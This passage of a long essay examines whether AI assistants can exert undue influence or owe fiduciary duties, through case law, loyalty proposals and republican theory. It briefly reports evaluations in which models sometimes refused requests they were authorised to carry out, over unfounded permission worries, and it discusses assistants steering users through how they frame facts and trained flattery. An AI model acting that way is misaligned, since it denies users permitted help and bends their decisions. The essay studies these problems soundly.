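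Lord Nicholls refused to drop the requirement that the transaction call for explanation. Without it, a court would have to presume that undue influence produced every Christmas present from a child to a parent and every client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. He thought people would rightly ridicule such a law. A transaction needs a stronger explanation the more it disadvantages the weaker party.

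For certain relationships, courts conclusively presume that one person had influence over the other, but they never conclusively presume that he abused it. The examples in *Etridge* are parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, and other cases add religious advisers and their followers. So a solicitor can't defend himself by proving that his client never listened to him, though he can still show that he didn't abuse his influence.

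| How the claimant proceeds | Did the other party have influence? | Did he abuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual undue influence | She proves it | She proves it |
| Presumed, from trust shown on the facts | She proves it | The court infers it from a transaction that calls for explanation, unless he answers |
| Presumed, from a listed relationship | The court presumes it, and he can't dispute it | The court infers it from a transaction that calls for explanation, unless he answers |

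Judges left husbands and wives off the list because it is not unusual for a wife to give her husband a great deal, out of affection or for other reasons. They knew that husbands often had influence over their wives and could misuse it. A wife can still prove that she trusted her husband with their finances and that he abused that trust. The presumption about parents and children concerns a parent's influence over a child, so it would not normally help the woman if she blamed her son.

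No court has put AI assistants on the list, and there is a good case for leaving them off. Some people consult an assistant about everything and others use it only to convert ounces into grams, so a conclusive presumption of influence would often be false. Mills (2023), in *Undue Reticence on Undue Influence?*, endorses a criticism of the existing list by the judge Sir Kim Lewison, who argued that a conclusive presumption makes sense only if no evidence could contradict it or if some policy justifies ignoring the facts. Lewison thought neither was true, and questioned how much influence family doctors still have over their patients. The woman doesn't need the list, because three years of following the assistant's recommendations without exception should be enough to prove that she trusted it.

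### The nun, the student and the retired teacher

The classic case on presumed undue influence is *Allcard v. Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. Miss Allcard, a wealthy merchant's daughter, had joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given it all she had. She left in 1879 and later sued the lady superior, Miss Skinner, to get her money back. In February 1887, The Spectator wrote about the trial, describing her as unusually intelligent and noting that she had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

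Lindley found no proof that Miss Skinner or the sisterhood's spiritual director, Mr Nihill, had used any influence beyond what came with their positions. Miss Allcard had given out of her own enthusiasm and her willing submission to the rules. He admitted that letting her claim undue influence was going a long way, but he still thought she had been under a pressure that she couldn't resist while it lasted. No independent adviser had told her that her promise to give up her property wasn't legally binding, or that she wouldn't get the property back if she left. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

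In the simpler case of *Tate v Williamson* (1866), an Oxford undergraduate sold his estate for half its value to the man who had become his financial adviser, and then drank himself to death at 24. His executors asked the court to undo the sale, and it did. Lord Chelmsford declined to define the limits of the court's power, remarking that judges had always been careful not to. Because the adviser had got a bargain out of a client who relied on him, the court did not need to decide whether innocent influence would have been enough to undo the sale.

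Later judges have had to decide that. In the Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the giver was Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone and had trouble getting about. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him clinging to railings outside a supermarket and took him home. She then did his shopping, visited him in hospital and cooked for him. Three times he suggested giving her his savings, and she politely said nothing. The fourth time, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. They came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets. Selling them created a tax bill of almost £50,000, but he had only about £27,000 left in cash. He died two months later without a will, and a cousin sued.

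The trial judge believed that the gift had been Pritler's own idea, free of any pressure, and let Mrs Osborn keep it, but the Court of Appeal set it aside. Sir Martin Nourse's main reason was that Pritler couldn't consider how much he was giving away or what tax he would owe, because nobody had told him. Lord Justice Ward put more weight on a textbook's statement that the problem in these cases is "not lack of understanding but lack of independence". The woman with the mortgage is far better informed than Pritler was, so Nourse's reason doesn't apply to her, though Ward's might.

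In *Hammond*, the capability gap, if there was one, favoured the giver, Pritler. The trial judge thought that he had kept much of a formidable intellect and that Mrs Osborn had no great academic attainment. Miss Allcard was no fool either. In both cases the influence came from trust, care or obedience, and need not have come from the other party's ability to predict or out-argue the giver. This counts against verdict (c), the view that the capability gap creates a presumption of undue influence. An English court would not presume undue influence merely because an adviser was much cleverer than the person it advised, and might presume it even where the adviser was not clever at all.

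The capability gap is more relevant to proof. Lindley explained that courts had set aside gifts without evidence of undue influence because the circumstances made such evidence impossible to get. Evidence would be even harder to get against an adviser that plans its sentences better than its listener can follow them. But an investigator can rerun an AI assistant under changed conditions, which nobody could do with Miss Skinner. If such tests were reliable, Lindley's reason for the presumption would be weaker against an AI adviser than against a human one. The tests wouldn't answer Ward's objection, because proof that the assistant hadn't steered the listener would not show that the listener had decided independently.

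### Excessive dependence or exploitation

Lawyers have never agreed on why courts set these transactions aside. In *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1997), the legal scholars Birks and Chin would treat every case of improper pressure as duress. In the remaining cases, they argue, the claimant can undo the transaction because she has become excessively dependent on the other party and the relationship has markedly impaired her ability to judge for herself. She can do so even if the other party did nothing wicked.

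Bigwood (2011), in *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand*, sees the problem as the stronger party's abuse of power, and so places presumed undue influence with the rules for fiduciaries. A fiduciary can take advantage of the person who trusts him, and a large benefit gives him a motive to do so. Since abuse is hard to detect, courts traditionally assumed that a fiduciary who received such a benefit had abused his position unless he proved otherwise. Bigwood accepts that an innocent fiduciary will sometimes lose a gift under this rule, but thinks the need to deter disloyal ones justifies it. The rule exists to prevent exploitation, though a court can apply it without proof that exploitation occurred.

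*Allcard* supports both sides. Lindley wrote that the doctrine exists to save people from being victimised by others, and that courts have never set gifts aside merely because the giver was foolish. This suggests that the doctrine is aimed at exploitation. Yet he found no unfair conduct by Miss Skinner, and his colleague Lord Justice Cotton said that the court intervenes on grounds of public policy and not because the recipient has done anything wrong. Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient".

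A 2004 case supports Birks and Chin, at least on whether undue influence requires wrongdoing. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports that a woman who had received a gift stressed on appeal that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing, but she lost. The court looked at the circumstances of the gift and the continuing relationship between the parties, not at any specific act. It held that if ordinary motives could not explain the gift, the influence presumed from a relationship of trust should not work to the giver's disadvantage. Other judges have taken the opposite view. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Chandra* (2011), as Sheehan reports, Lord Justice Patten thought that the earlier cases' language of abuse, exploitation and domination implied conscious wrongdoing. Lord Nicholls said in *Etridge* that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety".

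The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries, returned to the question in 2022 in *Nature Resorts Ltd v First Citizens Bank Ltd*. The case concerned a company that owned an estate in Tobago. Its owner, Mr Dankou, agreed to sell most of his shares to buyers who needed a bank loan, and the bank took a mortgage over the estate as security. When the buyers defaulted, the company tried to escape the mortgage by claiming that a lawyer, Richard Wheeler, had exercised undue influence over Dankou, but it lost.

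As Mills explains, the judges accepted that undue influence need not be a civil wrong, approving the reasoning in *Pesticcio* and at least part of Birks and Chin's analysis. The test is whether the person exercised free judgment. But the judges thought that a client's relationship with a lawyer shouldn't necessarily raise a presumption of undue influence where the lawyer has no interest in the deal beyond his usual fees. That is easier to explain if the law is guarding against exploitation, because a client can depend just as heavily on a lawyer with no such interest. Mills adds that the judgment in *Pesticcio* uses the word "victim" for the influenced person, which Birks and Chin thought implied some wickedness by the other party.

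Mindy Chen-Wishart, as Sheehan summarises her work, argues that no account focused on only one of the parties can succeed, and that undue influence concerns the relationship between them. Sheehan takes a similar view, arguing that the law protects deferential trust, in which a person lets the other make up her mind for her. Someone can abuse that trust without meaning to do wrong. On this account, the influenced person still acts intentionally, but the other party causes her reasoning to leave out considerations that she would normally weigh.

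The disagreement affects who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a judge thinks it as likely as not that a carer abused a patient's trust to get a gift. In *Johnson v Buttress* (1936), the High Court of Australia required the recipient to prove that the gift was free, so the carer would lose. Under *Etridge*, the presumption only means that the court may infer abuse if the carer offers no good answer. The patient must still persuade the judge, and so would lose. Bigwood criticises *Etridge* for this, arguing that trusting people are as easy to exploit as they ever were. The English courts may not have gone as far as Bigwood fears, because a few months after *Etridge* the court in *Hammond* still required the recipient, Mrs Osborn, to prove that the gift was free, and found that she had not.

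### An adviser that gains nothing

If Birks and Chin are right, a finding of undue influence does not depend on whether the company behind the assistant earns anything from the woman's mortgage. A judge would ask whether years of relying on the assistant had markedly impaired her ability to decide for herself. Her record of never going against its advice is fairly strong evidence of deferential trust.

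It is weaker evidence of excessive dependence, since deferring to a good adviser can be sensible. A growing capability gap doesn't reduce anyone's ability to judge. If a new version of the assistant were twice as good at predicting her, she would still be just as capable of thinking about her house. A judge would want to know whether she could still disagree. She might, for example, have objected if the assistant had recommended something against her wishes, such as cutting her son out of her life.

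The same problem arises when people help adults with mental disabilities make decisions. These adults may need a great deal of help, and its purpose is to let them decide for themselves, so heavy reliance can't be enough to make the help undue. *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* (Craigie, 2021) identifies six ways of understanding undue influence. Some concern the method of influence, some concern whether the person's will was overborne, and one allows undue influence to be inferred from the situation. A finding that the woman relied heavily on her assistant would, by itself, satisfy hardly any of them.

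Her claim is much weaker on Bigwood's account, because the assistant had the opportunity to exploit her but no apparent motive. In *Johnson v Buttress*, Justice Dixon gave three reasons for making the recipient of a gift justify it. First, the recipient is likely to know more than the giver about the transaction and what might make it invalid. Second, he chose to accept a benefit that may have come from abusing his position. Third, the two are so close that outsiders can hardly work out why the giver acted. An AI adviser that knows its user well fits the first and third reasons better than most human recipients do, but the assistant has accepted no benefit. Bigwood also cites an American court's observation that the burden of proof stays with the person complaining unless there is a suspicious benefit or other evidence of wrongdoing.

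The presumption may not arise in the woman's case, because her mortgage has an obvious explanation. Lord Nicholls thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts didn't ordinarily call for explanation, because wives often have good reasons to give such guarantees, however anxious they are. A mother's wish to help her son is just as ordinary. But nothing suggests that this woman lives off her son's business, as a wife may live off her husband's, and at 58 she has less time to recover from a loss. The Privy Council was also talking about people in business when it said that an ordinary mortgage should rarely call for explanation. A full mortgage on her only home might therefore need explaining where the smaller loan would not.

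*Nature Resorts* is the closest case to hers, because Wheeler stood to gain nothing from the mortgage beyond his fees. A monthly subscription to an AI assistant looks much like a lawyer's usual fee, since the company would collect it whatever she decided about the house. A commission from the lender would be different, because it would give the company an interest in her signing. A company that trains its assistant to give answers that users thank it for is harder to classify. It earns nothing from her mortgage, but it may profit because encouragement keeps her coming back. If the assistant encouraged her for that reason, one could say the company had put its interests before hers, which is how Lord Nicholls described the typical abuse of trust. No case in this line has settled whether such an indirect benefit is enough.

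It probably wouldn't matter that the money went to her son and not to the assistant. Miss Skinner's sisterhood used its funds for charitable work, and Bowen wrote of people who benefit "directly or indirectly" from a gift. There is some support for the view that the influencer needn't benefit personally. But typically, as when a wife guarantees a loan under her husband's influence, the influencer wants the loan to be made. Nothing suggests that the assistant, or the company that runs it, wanted the woman's son to get his loan.

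### Influence without a human influencer

These cases involved only humans. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, consider influence that comes through an AI system. They recognise that such systems can improve people's decisions by giving them expertise and advice fitted to their circumstances, but they also see a risk of undue influence. They find the doctrine difficult to apply to AI because courts have generally applied it to influence between humans, whereas an AI system isn't sentient and serves purposes that humans have defined.

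How serious this difficulty is depends on what the doctrine is for. If a court has to find exploitation, it needs someone who exploited, and it is hard to treat an assistant with no conscience as that person. Pawlowski (2018), in *Undue Influence*, would merge the doctrine into the law of unconscionable dealing, which deals with people who take advantage of someone else's serious weakness. That would make the woman's case harder. Australian courts have developed this law furthest, and they apply it strictly. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a gambling addict who bet very large sums claimed that a casino had preyed on his addiction. The High Court of Australia rejected his claim and, as Sheehan reports, required proof of a predatory state of mind, for which inadvertence or heedlessness is not enough. A company whose assistant learned by accident to exploit lonely customers could hardly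 have had that state of mind.

Bigwood opposes such a merger, though for reasons unrelated to AI. A person at a disadvantage in an ordinary bargain would protect her own interests if she could, but a person who trusts deferentially has stopped trying to, which exposes her to betrayal. The second description fits a woman who does whatever her assistant recommends better than it fits a gambler facing a casino.

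Birks and Chin's account is easier to apply to an adviser that has no mind, because the defect lies in the claimant's judgment. But they attribute that defect to a relationship between two parties, so a judge would have to decide who the second party is. The woman trusts the assistant, but the only party she could sue is the company, which she may never have thought about. A court could reasonably treat the company as the party with influence, because it built the assistant, sells it as something to confide in, and can change how it behaves.

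Another solution is to judge AI systems by objective standards instead of asking about states of mind. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, describes a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat the systems as "risky agents without intentions" and apply such standards, including those for fiduciaries when the systems do a fiduciary's work. Marks thinks companies that market their systems as advisers, therapists and companions invite people to delegate decisions and become vulnerable through trust. If Marks is right, such a company would find it hard to deny that a relationship existed, whatever duties of loyalty should follow from it.

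### What a court can undo

Even if a court accepted that an AI assistant could exercise undue influence, the doctrine would not support verdict (a), the view that the gap makes all the assistant's advice manipulative, because courts review particular gifts and contracts. The law conclusively presumes that a solicitor has influence over his client while he acts for her, yet nobody would say he unduly influences her each time he tells her to keep a receipt. On Lord Nicholls's reasoning, a rule that condemned everything a trusted adviser said would be as absurd as one that treated every Christmas present as suspect. His approach is close to verdict (c), except that trust and a transaction that needs explaining together shift the burden.

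The law's focus on transactions also limits what the woman could achieve by winning. Her contract is with the lender, which may know nothing about her assistant. Under *Etridge*, whenever someone offers to stand surety for a spouse's or unmarried partner's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure that person understands what the transaction could mean in practice. Lord Nicholls conceded that these steps would not prevent all undue influence, and he thought banks couldn't be expected to investigate what couples say to each other at home.

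A careful lender might take similar precautions when a mother mortgages her house for her son. But it would be worried about pressure from the son, and would have no obvious reason to ask what she had discussed with the assistant. Unless the lender knew, or the law treated it as knowing, that the assistant had unduly influenced her, she would probably still have to repay the loan. Recovering her losses from the company wouldn't be simple either, because courts don't award ordinary damages for undue influence. They sometimes order compensation when they can't unwind a transaction, but here the company received nothing it could give back.

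Much of what people ask AI advisers about involves no transaction. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* finds significant gaps in British law in four situations, including one in which an AI companion gradually reinforces an ideology until its user's politics become more intolerant. The law of undue influence would not fill the gap in that example, because the user has made no gift or contract for a judge to set aside. The same would be true if the woman had asked her assistant whether to retire early, move nearer to her son or stop speaking to her sister.

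## What a trusted adviser owes

Courts can set aside a gift or a contract, but most advice leads to neither. People still judge such advice by standards that depend on their relationship with the adviser. In *I Thought We Were Friends!*, Duncan (2025) tries to explain why. Duncan focuses on influence that works by giving good reasons, which philosophers usually treat as the most respectful kind, and argues that the relationship between two people affects whether even this kind of influence is appropriate.

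Suppose a stranger in a restaurant tells a diner to try the steamed clams instead of the fried mussels because the place is known for its clams. He will probably thank her. If she says instead that the clams would be better for his cholesterol, he may think that his cholesterol is none of her business. A close friend can say the same thing without offending him, and he might reasonably be annoyed if the friend thought of it and kept quiet.

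Duncan explains the difference by care, vulnerability and trust. Friends care about each other's lives as a whole, while a tutor's concern covers only a pupil's studies, so a friend may comment on more. But people give a friend's opinion extra weight, so it can hurt them more. In Duncan's main example, Phelipé wants to go to a party the night before an important test. He has recently resolved to put his studies first, and believes he will leave early enough. His friend Alex accurately reminds him of the times he stayed too late, and urges him not to go. Alex has good reasons, and the matter is Alex's business. Duncan still thinks Alex has chosen badly, because Phelipé is likely to accept Alex's picture of him as someone who can't keep a resolution. Alex could instead have said that he trusted Phelipé to leave on time, and advised him on how to do it. Duncan considers Alex's conduct less than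 ideal, but doesn't call it wrong.

An assistant could make the same mistake with the woman and her mortgage. Suppose she has lent her son money twice before and once told the assistant that she can never refuse him. A bank clerk who brought this up would be prying, but an assistant she has confided in for years might let her down by not mentioning it. Telling her that she always gives in, though, could convince her that she has no say in the matter. The assistant could use the same knowledge better by asking what limit she wants to set before she next sees her son. So knowing someone well gives an adviser more reason to speak and more ways to do harm. That is hard to reconcile with verdict (a), that the capability gap makes all the assistant's advice manipulative.

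The comparison with friendship is imperfect. Duncan describes friends as happier when the other does well, and we have no good reason to think this of an assistant. It isn't true of every professional either. People follow a solicitor's advice because he is competent and the law requires him to act in their interests, whether or not he likes them.

### Why the law lets people depend on experts

A homeowner whose estate agent finds no buyer can't tell whether the agent was lazy, the price was too high or the market had slumped. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, uses this example to show why clients can't easily protect themselves. The owner could watch the agent more closely, but she hired him because she lacks his skills. Detailed instructions would stop him from using the judgment she is paying for. Paying him by results helps only a little. On a 5% commission, he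 gets $50 for raising the price by $1,000, so he has no incentive to do $100 worth of extra work to get that increase.

Fiduciary law lets the expert use his judgment and holds him accountable for it afterwards. His two main duties are loyalty and care. Loyalty requires him to act in the client's best interests, and he may have a conflicting interest only if he fully discloses it and the client consents. Care requires him to be as competent as a prudent person with the same skills. Lawyers often add a duty of confidentiality. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares on what a client has told him, which breaches his duty even if the client loses nothing.

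A duty of loyalty can forbid conduct that harms nobody. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, quotes an example from the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards about the American retailer Target. The company had worked out which customers were pregnant, and found that they disliked getting coupons that showed it knew. So it hid the baby coupons among irrelevant ones, such as coupons for wine glasses and lawnmower blades. Nobody was injured, so a duty of care would not have prohibited this. A duty of loyalty would have, because Target was using private knowledge of its customers to influence them for its own benefit. It would also prohibit an AI assistant from steering a user towards a mortgage to earn its company a commission.

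Courts can impose these duties on people outside the traditional professions. In *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), a US appeals court held that an investment adviser was a fiduciary, although the job did not automatically make him one. He had presented himself as expert and trustworthy, and had gained influence over his client by claiming knowledge that the client could not check.

This is the best precedent against verdict (a). The client knew less than the adviser and couldn't check what he did. Under verdict (a), roughly those facts make advice manipulative, but the court treated them as a reason to hold the adviser to a higher standard. If they made his advice wrongful, he could meet that standard only by saying nothing, even though it requires him to serve the client loyally.

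A defender of verdict (a) could reply that the law may tolerate manipulation by experts because society needs them. If so, we would expect judges to describe ordinary medical advice as a necessary evil, and they don't. A better reply is that fiduciary law developed for advisers who judge the subject better than their clients do, few of whom could predict how a client would react to each possible wording. The precedent therefore covers only part of the capability gap, though the Target example suggests that a duty of loyalty can also deal with an adviser who exploits such predictions for gain.

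### Proposals for AI advisers

Lawyers began applying these ideas to online services long before chatbots became popular. According to TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, Ian Kerr observed in 2001 that some internet providers' relationships with their users had every element of a fiduciary relationship. The legal scholar Jack Balkin made the idea influential. His *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) called such companies "information fiduciaries" and argued that the model could protect privacy without violating the constitutional right to free speech. Under this model, Facebook and Google would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do.

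Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that these duties could do much about companies with huge market shares whose business depends on surveillance. They feared that the proposal would make people complacent about the companies' power and less willing to regulate them more strongly. They also saw a conflict with company law, because directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites their warning that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties is close to a contradiction.

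Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that healthcare and finance companies already owe duties to patients and clients, which sometimes override their duties to shareholders. This answers the objection about company law fairly well where customers pay for the advice. It works less well for a company that earns most of its income from advertising, since loyalty to users would threaten that income. The worry about complacency remains in either case, because a duty of loyalty doesn't reduce the number of people who depend on one company.

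Marks thinks the original proposal failed because it chose the wrong companies. People don't give a social network a task with a defined purpose, or trust it as they may trust an AI adviser. Marks also argues that what an AI system says can create the duty. Suppose the company advertises its assistant as a general helper, but the assistant tells the woman that it understands her finances better than anyone and that she can leave the mortgage to it. Although nobody at the company wrote that sentence, it could help make the company a fiduciary, much as the adviser in *Burdett* became one partly by presenting himself as trustworthy. The duty would fall on the deployer, the business that offers the system to users. The case for a duty would be weaker if she had merely imagined that a general chatbot was a financial expert.

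Two other proposals start from how a system is designed. Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021), in *AI Loyalty by Design*, complain that debates about fairness and transparency overlook whom a system works for. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it designs a conversational system to seem attentive and understanding. In one of Erickson's examples, a platform that has taken money from payday lenders ought to disclose this to a user who asks about small-business loans.

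In their brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues make the narrowest proposal. Developers and deployers would owe loyalty only when a system acts for a user with delegated authority, as when it books a hotel or makes a purchase. The group doesn't think disclosure is enough, because a user needs time, skill and alternatives to use it, and may never see the options the system rejected. The same is true of advice, since the woman can't consider a cheaper lender her assistant never mentioned.

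| Proposal | What it would require in the mortgage case |
|---|---|
| Balkin | The company may not turn what she has told it about her savings and fears against her |
| Aguirre and colleagues | The company designs the assistant to benefit her first, or at least tells her about any conflict it can't avoid |
| Marks | If the assistant acted as her financial adviser, the company takes no kickback from the lender, doesn't exploit her emotional reliance, keeps her confidences and provides a competent service, whatever its terms of use say |
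| Erickson | The assistant discloses any conflict and warns her that she could lose the house, but leaves the decision to her |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Probably nothing if it only advises. If it applies for the loan, the company discloses any commission, doesn't favour its partners at her expense, uses her data only for the application, and gets her consent before the assistant submits it |

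The last row shows why a proposal's scope matters. The woman can lose her house whether she signs a form on the assistant's advice or the assistant submits it for her. A rule that covers only systems that act may be easier to write, but it leaves out the situation most like a visit to a solicitor.

The proposals also differ on who could impose the duty. Marks thinks courts can begin now, without new legislation. According to the Stanford brief, this is unlikely because the ordinary law of agency, which covers people who act on another's behalf, requires the client to control what the agent does, and users don't control the company. That is a good objection to treating the company as the woman's agent, but it doesn't rule out a duty based on trust and expertise, as in *Burdett*. A court that followed *Burdett* could find a duty even where the assistant only talked. But the rule in that case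 was made for a man who gave the advice himself, and the court would have to extend it to a company's software.

### Peers, licences and courts

When a client sues a human adviser, the judge doesn't have to understand the work as well as the adviser does, because other members of the profession can tell the court what a prudent colleague would have done. A regulator can also take away the adviser's licence, and the adviser knows this when giving the advice. These safeguards are a large part of why it is reasonable to depend on an expert one can't check.

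A mortgage broker could read the transcript and say whether it was prudent for the assistant to recommend that a 58-year-old woman put up her only home. But suppose a later version of the assistant recommends the loan because of a forecast about her son's firm. The forecast draws on thousands of details in a way no broker can follow, and the assistant's forecasts are usually right. If a broker testifies that he would never have recommended the loan, that may only show that he knows less than the assistant. A court that held the assistant to the broker's standard would penalise good advice for being unusual, but if it excused the assistant because no human is qualified to criticise it, the duty of care would no longer require anything.

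Other AI systems could act as peers. Kolt describes research on using AI systems to monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because people can't keep up with the agents' speed and scale. But the monitors may have the same faults as the agents, and a failure could do more damage if people had come to rely on the monitors. A second opinion from another company's assistant would be worth more if the two companies had trained their systems differently, since two assistants that had both learned to please hopeful parents would agree because each was saying what the parents wanted to hear.

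Results are another possible check, and they work better for an AI adviser than for a human. Suppose an adviser says that three in ten of the loans it recommends will fail, and four in ten do. For a broker with 20 such clients, that means eight failures where he predicted six, and he would do at least that badly by luck nearly a quarter of the time. For an assistant with 1,000 such users, it means 400 failures where it predicted 300, which is almost impossible to put down to luck if the failures are independent. A recession could cause many of them at once, so a court would need to compare similar loans made at the same time. Even then, the record would show only how reliable the assistant usually was, not whether its advice to this woman was careful, and she would have to wait years for that record.

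The threat of punishment doesn't carry over to the assistant itself. Kolt notes that an AI agent doesn't necessarily value money or its reputation, so the prospect of losing a licence may not affect it. Training it to care about its own wealth would create the kind of conflict of interest the law tries to prevent. But the company can be deterred, which is a good reason to place the duty on it. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail from incompetence rather than bad motives. A penalty can't make a system competent during a conversation, but the risk of one can make a company test the system more thoroughly before release.

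Courts should find loyalty easier to judge than care. A judge can find that a lender paid the company for each borrower without understanding the forecast. Fiduciary law also bars a fiduciary from keeping the profit from a transaction in which he had a conflict of interest, a rule Boine lists among the parts of loyalty. The rule doesn't depend on whether the advice was good, so it would still work however large the capability gap was.

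Disloyalty is harder to prove if it comes from training. If the company rewarded the assistant for answers that users thanked it for, no payment will appear in the accounts. An investigator could look at the training records and rerun the assistant under changed conditions, but the judge would depend on experts to interpret the results. Candour is also hard to assess. American agency law expects an agent to pass on important facts that he knows or should know, and Kolt points out that scientists still can't reliably establish what an AI system "knows".

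Tests of current models also suggest that definite rules are easier to enforce than general ones. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* used 47 scenarios to test models that had been told their fiduciary duties. The models almost always asked for confirmation and refused kickbacks in the scenarios where these rules applied. They did less well when another model judged whether they had met the spirit of the duties. They sometimes refused requests they had authority to carry out, citing unjustified worries about permission. Such a model might decline to give any recommendation to someone who came for mortgage advice.

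The limited scope of the relationship also protects clients. *Fiduciary Law* (Frankel, 1983) compares fiduciaries with people in status relationships, such as parents, who may control nearly everything a child needs. A client depends on a fiduciary for one particular service, can usually choose another fiduciary, and may even have the fiduciary as a client, as when a doctor treats her own fund manager. The assistant advises the woman on her money, her health and her family, and doesn't need her advice about anything. She could switch to another assistant, but it would know nothing of the past several years unless she could take her records with her. In these respects her position is somewhere between a client's and a child's, and a duty designed for clients may be too weak to protect her.

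### A loyal adviser can still decide everything

Disloyalty is separate from influence. If the company secretly took a commission for recommending a lender, it would be disloyal even if the woman ignored the recommendation. She might still do whatever an assistant recommended if it had no conflict of interest, kept every confidence and gave excellent advice. Fiduciary law doesn't prohibit that. It sometimes allows one person to make another's decisions altogether, provided he makes them loyally and with care. For example, a trustee may choose investments for a beneficiary without asking her.

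A loyal adviser can also steer a client. Suppose the assistant believes that the mortgage would ruin her, and mentions the risk to the house first because it predicts that this will make her refuse. Neither the assistant nor the company gains anything, so the rules against self-dealing don't apply. The duty of good faith requires a fiduciary to do what he believes is best for the client, which seems, if anything, to favour the steering. Finding that the assistant was loyal would therefore not settle whether it had manipulated her.

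One reply is that loyalty requires more than wanting the best for someone. The ethics textbook chapter *The fiduciary relationship* describes an ideal in which the professional shares technical knowledge and the client remains responsible for decisions about her own life. Agency law partly supports this. Kolt explains that an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the client facts she would want to know, interpret her instructions in light of what she wants, and sometimes ask her to clarify them. Erickson applies the same idea to AI, arguing that a user who asks about vaping should get an answer and perhaps a warning, since the system is there to advise and has no moral authority over her. Duncan would add that friends often owe each other support in making their own choices, which Alex failed to give Phelipé.

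This reply improves the standard considerably. The assistant would have to mention the smaller loan even if it thought the woman should refuse any loan, and ask how she would feel about renting at 70 rather than assume it knew. But it would still influence her through which facts it put first and how it phrased the question. And if she has accepted its last hundred recommendations, she may accept the next one without weighing it, even when the assistant leaves the decision to her.

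She may not want to make the decision, and may tell the assistant to stop listing considerations and just say what she should do. Loyalty could then require it to answer, because that is her wish, or to hold back, so that she stays in charge. But people are allowed to delegate. A client can give a fund manager full discretion over her savings, and he does nothing wrong by using it, so it seems too strict to say that a loyal adviser must always make a client decide for herself. The assistant could recommend the smaller loan, give its main reason, say what would change its recommendation, and ask whether she would rather risk the house or disappoint her son, which she knows better than it does. That is probably enough for one evening. But fiduciary duties normally apply to one matter at a time, and an assistant could fulfil them in every conversation for ten years while its user gradually stopped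 making her own decisions.

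## Following the relationship over time

Suppose the woman gets ten years of honest and loyal advice, with no manipulative answers in the transcripts. In the first year, she checked what the assistant told her about savings accounts. By the tenth, she checks nothing and would find it hard to choose an account by herself. No single evening's advice caused this change, so a judge who thinks something has gone wrong has to examine the relationship over time.

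### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom in a way that suits this kind of complaint. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he explains that for the Romans a free person was someone with no master, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. Such a master may never interfere with the slave, who would then be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) describes Pettit's argument that slavery is as clear a case of unfreedom as there is, so a theory that implies a slave is free must be wrong.

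By Pettit's definition, people are free to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their affairs. Philosophers call this view republicanism, after the Roman republic. The condition it opposes is called domination.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gradually learns to predict his master's moods and uses this to stay on his good side, so that the master interferes less and less. The slave is better off, but republicans deny that he is any freer, because the master can still do whatever he likes. Similarly, if the woman came to know the assistant's habits as well as it knows hers, she could allow for its influence but would still be subject to a power that nobody checks.

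"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, and republicans disagree about what control requires. Some think it is enough that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, limit how the powerful party may act. Others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can now refuse her a drink in her own house, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. The woman could do something similar by telling the assistant not to help her lend her son money until a day after she first asks. But she never set limits on how the assistant may influence her view of the loan, and if she had, she couldn't easily tell whether it was keeping to them.

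Advice becomes power over a person as she comes to rely on it. An assistant can't force her to follow its advice, as a master with a whip could, so she can reject bad advice if she weighs each piece. But if she acts on nine in ten recommendations without checking them, whoever controls the recommendations can get her to do many things she would not otherwise have done. She is still free to leave, which is an important difference from slavery, though leaving gets harder as she loses the habit of deciding.

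### Whether a kind adviser wrongs her

If the assistant never misuses this power, it hasn't manipulated her on any of the five accounts of manipulation, just as a locksmith who could open every door in the street isn't a burglar if he never breaks in. People may still reasonably want someone to keep an eye on either of them.

Some philosophers doubt that domination adds anything to ordinary worries about interference. They think what people really want is security against interference, and that someone with an exceptionally kind master already has much of it. On this view, the woman has little to complain about if the company is very unlikely to abuse its position. Republicans answer that she would still have a master, and that the remedy is to reduce the master's power rather than make the master kinder.

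The disagreement matters less for an AI assistant than for a human master, because the assistant's character can change. The company could retrain it overnight, sell it to a new owner or start taking money from lenders, and the woman would keep trusting it out of habit. So even someone who cares only about the risk of interference should care who can change the assistant and who would notice if they did.

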